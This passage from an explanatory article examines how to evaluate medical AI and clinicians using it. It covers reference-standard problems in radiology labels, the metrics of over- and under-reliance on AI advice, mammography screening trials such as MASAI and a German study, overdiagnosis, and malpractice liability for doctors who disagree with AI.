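For the first version, two board-certified radiologists chose 50 difficult cases that each had one unambiguous diagnosis visible in the image, and left out those with many plausible diagnoses. Board-certified radiologists averaged 83% on these cases and the best AI model 30%, so passing a case to a radiologist made sense. If the cases for version 2.0 were chosen the same way, its handover index applies to cases that a specialist can probably solve, and provides little evidence about cases on which specialists disagree.

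The index, as The Decoder describes it, also doesn't measure how well the person handles the cases the model passes on. Suppose a model passes on 60 of the 200 cases. A person who is right on 83% of them would get about 50 right, while a trainee who is right on 45%, as trainees were in the first version, would get 27, but the model's index would be the same.

Passing a case to a trainee might make the result worse. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the first version of the exam, 6 points above the trainees. A trainee could still help with the cases that this model gets wrong, but only if the model can identify them. The lab could test part of this with its existing data by calculating how often its radiologists were right on the cases that each model passed on.

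### One person, several people or more information

The best place to send a case depends on why it is difficult.

| Source of the difficulty | Medical example | Sentiment example | What is likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI lacks a skill that people have | A clear fracture the AI misses | Sarcasm that nearly every reader notices | One person |
| People overlook different things | A small nodule near the collarbone | One critical remark in a long review | Several people |
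| The input lacks a decisive fact | A hazy patch that could be infection or fluid | "So he did it again" | More information |
| The boundary between labels is disputed | A borderline plasma cell | A film review with praise and criticism | Several people, with a record of the split |

In the example of 1,000 cases, one clinician was right on 160 of the 200 ambiguous ones. If clinicians make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three would be right on about 179. The third needs to read a case only when the first two disagree, so the vote would take about 464 readings instead of 600.

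Extra readers help much less when the image doesn't show the answer. The patient's temperature, an earlier scan or a biopsy might settle such a case, but a biopsy carries risks and a CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, so doctors can't order them every time an AI is unsure.

Labels based only on the original image can make the extra information from further tests look less useful than it is. Suppose further tests led to the correct diagnosis in all 200 ambiguous cases. The true score would be 96.8%, but the score measured against the panel's labels would be 91.1%. The panel was right on about 72% of those cases, so the evaluators would mark more than 50 correct diagnoses as mistakes.

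For sentiment, sending an ambiguous text to one person can lower the score. Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts split readers 60 to 40, the ground truth is the majority label of five readers, and the AI always gives the more popular answer. On those 200 texts, the AI would match about 137 labels and a single reader about 107, by the panel calculation in an earlier section. Sending them to the reader would therefore lower the score on all 1,000 texts by about 3 percentage points. If the AI were only guessing on the 200 texts, it would match about 100, and sending them to the reader would raise the score slightly.

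Asking several readers makes more sense if the purpose is to find out how an audience will react, but stopping when the first two agree works badly here. Two readers will agree on 52% of these ambiguous texts, so a company that stopped there would record more than half of them as clear. It would do better to ask a fixed number of people and record how their answers split.

Further information helps with some texts. A company that receives the message "Great service, as always" could check whether the customer's last three orders arrived late, or ask the customer. Either could reveal what the customer meant, which is useful if the label describes the customer's attitude.

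Sending the film review to a human wouldn't help, and the company wouldn't need to if it added a "mixed" label. A human wouldn't help with the sentence about the ban on night flights either, until the company decided whether annotators should label it from the residents' point of view or the airline's.

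## How should clinicians working with AI be tested?

When an AI advises a clinician who makes the decision, a test has to compare the clinician's answers with and without the advice. Similar clinicians may supply the labels, form the comparison group and use the tool. In *CheXpert*, for example, five radiologists set the ground truth and three others served as the comparison. If researchers gave an AI's predictions to more radiologists with the same training and scored their answers against the same labels, they would mainly learn whether the AI made those radiologists agree more with other radiologists.

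Using a panel of radiologists to label the test cases is a problem when the panel misses the same findings as the radiologists being tested. Suppose CT scans show that 100 patients have a lung nodule, and both groups overlook the same 10 nodules on X-ray. The AI points out six of them. Radiologists who accept this advice find 96 nodules instead of 90, but the panel's labels turn the six extra findings into false alarms, so the test counts the AI's most useful advice as harmful.

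Clinicians may also have produced some of the AI's training data. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe an AI trained on radiologists' reports and annotations as well as biopsy results. Such an AI may repeat some of the radiologists' mistakes, and testing it against labels from similar radiologists would not reveal them.

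### AI advice in the labels

The people who label a test set may see the AI's answers too. Suppose an AI reports pneumonia on X-rays where only 40% of radiologists would agree with it unaided. A panel of five, deciding by majority vote, would side with the AI 32% of the time. If seeing the AI's answer persuades a quarter of the radiologists who would have disagreed, agreement rises to 55% and the panel sides with the AI 59% of the time. The AI's measured accuracy on these X-rays nearly doubles, although its answers have not changed.

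Something similar may have happened in the study of chatbot answers described earlier, where medical experts reported more errors after reading comments from previous reviewers and GPT-5. Some comments probably pointed out real errors, but the final labels alone don't show how many did.

Clinicians taking the test, like annotators labeling data, can record their own answer before they see the AI's and note the reason for any later change. Without that first answer, evaluators can't tell whether a clinician followed wrong advice or would have made the same mistake alone.

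### Scoring trust in advice

A simple way to score trust in an AI is to count two kinds of mistake:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Evaluators need to measure both over-reliance (accepting wrong AI advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), because a clinician could avoid one of these errors entirely by rejecting or accepting all advice. Measuring either requires knowing which advice was correct.

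Suppose an AI reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray and a radiologist disagrees. A panel then votes three to two for pneumonia, so the radiologist is marked as having rejected correct advice. If one of the three had voted the other way, the radiologist would be credited with catching the AI's mistake, and a colleague who accepted the AI's advice would be marked as relying on it too much instead of using it well.

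Such reversals could be common. If 60% of specialists favour one answer, two panels of five specialists drawn at random will reach different majority verdicts 43% of the time. The same problem arises when a person overrules an AI that calls the mixed film review positive, except that no later test can show which label is correct.

Disputed cases can affect a clinician's overall score. In this example, the panel was nearly unanimous on 80 cases and split three to two on the other 20.

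| | Clear cases | Disputed cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 2 of 72 (3%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 8 of 84 (10%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 2 of 8 (25%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |

Ten of the clinician's 14 apparent mistakes are on disputed cases. On those cases, the clinician accepted half the AI's advice whichever way the panel voted, so labels chosen by coin toss would have given about the same result. The clinician looks much worse at using the AI in the overall figures than in the clear cases alone.

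Evaluators should therefore report clear and disputed cases separately. For clear cases, they can give the two rates above. For disputed cases, they can report how often the clinician followed the advice and what share of specialists would have given the same final answer, without marking either choice wrong. If a biopsy or follow-up later settles a disputed case, they can score the clinician's final answer against that result.

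Separate reporting needs a larger test because a good AI rarely gives wrong advice on clear cases. The example has only eight clear cases with wrong advice, and accepting that advice in two of them is compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 3% to 65%. Researchers can create more of these cases by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Studies that use an AI's ordinary advice often find small effects. In the chest X-ray data from the previous section, radiologists were only 0.4 percentage points more accurate with AI than without it, or four more correct decisions per 1,000. The labels were opinions, so changing a modest number of them could remove or reverse such a small difference.

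*ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a study in which AI support raised mammogram readers' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. It also cites a review in which AI working alone beat radiologists in reader studies, where radiologists read a set of past cases for research (AUC 0.87 compared with 0.81). But the AI only performed about as well as radiologists when it was compared with the readings they had made during actual screening. Radiologists may read differently when no patient depends on the answer, and reader studies often contain an unusual mix of cases.

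Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews several experiments that compare clinicians under different kinds of advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Result | Basis for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to GPT-4 | 50 physicians, six written cases | Median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without | Experts' marks for diagnostic reasoning |
| Wrong suggestions | 27 radiologists, 50 mammograms | Correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones | A correct category for each mammogram |
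| Missed cancers | 10 screening readers, 60 examinations | Median sensitivity on cancers the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it | Whether the reader detected the cancer |
| Planted errors | 44 physicians, six written cases | Physicians reasoned less accurately when half the cases came with planted errors | A score for diagnostic reasoning |

In Goh and colleagues' GPT-4 trial, physicians with access to the model had no clear advantage over those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit is still possible. A different marking scheme would probably not change this result, because the experts marked both groups without knowing who had used GPT-4, and stricter marking would tend to lower both groups' scores.

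GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. That figure is more sensitive to the reference standard, since a scoring scheme that rewards well-written reasoning may favour a language model more than a scheme based on patient outcomes would. The trial didn't test why physicians failed to benefit from the model. It used a model from 2023 and was the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez's search found, so it gives little indication of how much current models would help.

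In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, which expresses how suspicious it looks. Two neighbouring categories can both be defensible, so a different panel might have accepted some of the "wrong" answers. But a few disputed categories could not explain falls in accuracy of 37 to 60 percentage points, so the finding that radiologists follow wrong AI suggestions would very likely hold.

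The size of the effect is less certain. Radiologists believed they were using a new AI product, but the researchers had made up its suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which encouraged trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez points out that systems in clinical use have a far lower error rate.

The missed-cancer study depends less on opinion because it measures whether readers detected cancers. The same readers examined the same cases with and without AI, so the difficulty of the cases does not explain the drop. However, the study was small, and its researchers deliberately included many AI errors. It suggests that tests should measure how readers perform when the AI flags nothing as well as when it gives advice, since they may look less carefully without a flag.

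In the trial with planted errors, the researchers chose the errors in the advice, so the result doesn't depend on a close vote. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but wrong advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes an unreviewed preprint in which deliberately harmful advice also led physicians to make many more harmful choices.

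Clinicians may respond to wrong advice from colleagues much as they do to wrong advice from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Adding a test group that receives a second opinion from a colleague could show how much of the over-reliance is specific to AI.

Planting errors in the AI's advice works best when the advice is clearly wrong. It can show whether a clinician catches an obvious mistake, but not whether the clinician was right to reject the AI's answer on an X-ray that specialists disagree about.

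### Cancers found and cancers missed

In breast screening, researchers can test clinicians without asking a panel to vote on each image. They can count the cancers that screening finds and the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Interval cancers can reveal mistakes that every reader made.

Including interval cancers also improves retrospective tests of AI alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which AI achieved an AUC of 0.93 on 30,724 examinations, measured against screen-detected and interval cancers together. Such a study can credit an AI for detecting cancers that radiologists missed, but it doesn't show how radiologists would respond to the AI's advice.

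The MASAI trial in Sweden tested radiologists and AI together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas. The detection rates below come from Sánchez's account of an earlier report on the trial.

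| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group also needed 44% less screen reading. Its interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes increases of up to 18%.

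These results do not depend on a panel's reading of the images, so a different panel of radiologists would not change the labels. The reference standard still has limits. Women usually have a biopsy only if the radiologists recall them for further tests, so the AI's advice influences which women receive a definite diagnosis. A cancer that the radiologists dismiss is counted only if it appears during follow-up.

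The sensitivity figures can also make the benefit look larger than it is. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. It rises whenever screening finds another cancer, even one that would never have harmed the woman. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary treatment.

AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Radiologists may have found many of the rest before they would have appeared at a later screening, while some may be overdiagnosed. If all 1.4 were overdiagnosed, leaving them out would lower sensitivity in the AI group from 80.5% to about 76%, compared with 74% in the standard group. This assumption is extreme, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so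 its data cannot be used to estimate how far off the assumption is.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes a more favourable view. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the paper considers a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Sensitivity in the trial was higher for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. That makes extensive overdiagnosis less likely, although some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm.

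### The German screening study

The German study is more concerning. Eisemann and colleagues compared 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with AI support and 201,079 whose radiologists used none. After statistical adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the other group. They recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3). More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, which radiologists found at a rate of 1.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.8 in the other. The difference in invasive cancers, 5.2 compared with 4.8, could be due to chance.

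The study was not randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms it had tagged "normal", then switched to other software for the rest. This left more cancers in the group without AI, so the unadjusted rates were much closer, at 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. The team's statistical checks support the adjustment, but about half of the reported gain depends on it. The authors' affiliations include Vara, which makes the AI.

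The study also helps explain the AI's strange scores in the mammography reanalysis described earlier. That reanalysis used 201,079 mammograms, exactly the number in this study's group without AI. The software had tagged 53.3% of those as normal and only 1.6% as highly suspicious. It gave no confident answer on most of the mammograms it didn't tag as normal, so counting all of them as predictions of cancer would make the AI look far worse than it was.

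One feature of the German system shows how hard it is to score trust in practice. Radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the AI's marks. If they judged it unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist reading the same mammogram might have caught some of them. Accepting the other 873 alerts was not necessarily a mistake, because a doctor can sensibly investigate a suspicious area that turns out to be harmless.

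The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues won't know how many of those alerts pointed to a real cancer until follow-up is complete, which will take two to three years. If 1% did, the radiologists rejected about 5% of all the correct alerts. If 5% did, they rejected about 22%.

Even when a woman is later diagnosed with cancer, someone must judge whether it was visible on her earlier mammogram before concluding that a radiologist should have accepted an alert. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) studied earlier mammograms from 429 women with interval cancers. Two radiologists decided together whether each mammogram was truly negative, showed minimal signs, or showed a missed cancer.

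Slow follow-up is also a problem because the software may change in the meantime. During the German study, Vara updated its product ten times and the underlying AI models three times. A new English trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). By the time researchers know how many interval cancers followed, hospitals may be using different versions of the tools. Outcome trials work best alongside quicker tests on clear cases, which researchers can repeat after each update.

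### Malpractice risk for doctors who disagree

A clinician who rejects an AI's advice may also have to defend that decision in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reported on experiments with mock jurors. The main figures come from a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI*.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two hypothetical malpractice cases. In each, a radiologist missed an abnormality and the patient suffered serious harm. The researchers varied whether an AI had also read the scan, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rate.

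| Missed brain bleed | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew its rate of missed findings | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the other case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI.

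The differences between randomly assigned groups are good evidence that an AI's answer can change how people judge the same decision by a doctor. The percentages themselves do not predict real verdicts, because mock jurors read short summaries and do not hear opposing experts.

Participants judged both cases after the correct answer was known. The study varied the information about the AI but not how hard the abnormality was to see. Suppose five other radiologists had read the brain scan without knowing what happened to the patient, and two of them, like the defendant, had seen no bleed. Jurors who heard only that the AI found the bleed might then mistake a disputed finding for an obvious one.

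Courts also see a biased selection of disagreements. A patient may sue when a doctor rejects an alert that turns out to be right, but a patient whose doctor correctly rejects a false alert has no injury to sue over. If 5% of the 1,156 rejected alerts in the German study pointed to real cancers, about 58 women might have grounds for complaint. Courts would not hear about the other 1,098 rejections, which would have spared women unnecessary tests.

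An earlier experiment has a similar limitation. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation, and the decision always harmed the patient. Such experiments show how people assign blame after harm, but not whether the decision was reasonable when the physician made it.

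Fear of blame could change how clinicians use AI. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worried about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves. A radiologist who accepts every alert for this reason will accept more wrong advice, though they will rarely reject advice that is right. A reader study without legal consequences could therefore underestimate how much clinicians over-rely on AI in a hospital.

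According to Bettelheim, Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the risk of being found liable. AJMC (2026) notes that the finding may not generalise, and that nobody knows whether double-checking would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

In some legal systems, court-appointed experts rather than juries determine malpractice liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines such systems. Experts could recognise that a scan was hard to read, but a single expert gives only one opinion on a disputed case and may be influenced by knowing the outcome. It would be fairer to give the original scan to several radiologists who know neither the outcome nor the AI's answer, and tell the court how many gave each reading.

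Sánchez cites advice that clinicians should write down why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and should have a reason other than that the AI made it. If the record includes the clinician's reading from before the AI's answer appeared, a court can judge the decision on what the clinician knew at the time, and researchers can measure how the AI's advice changed that decision.
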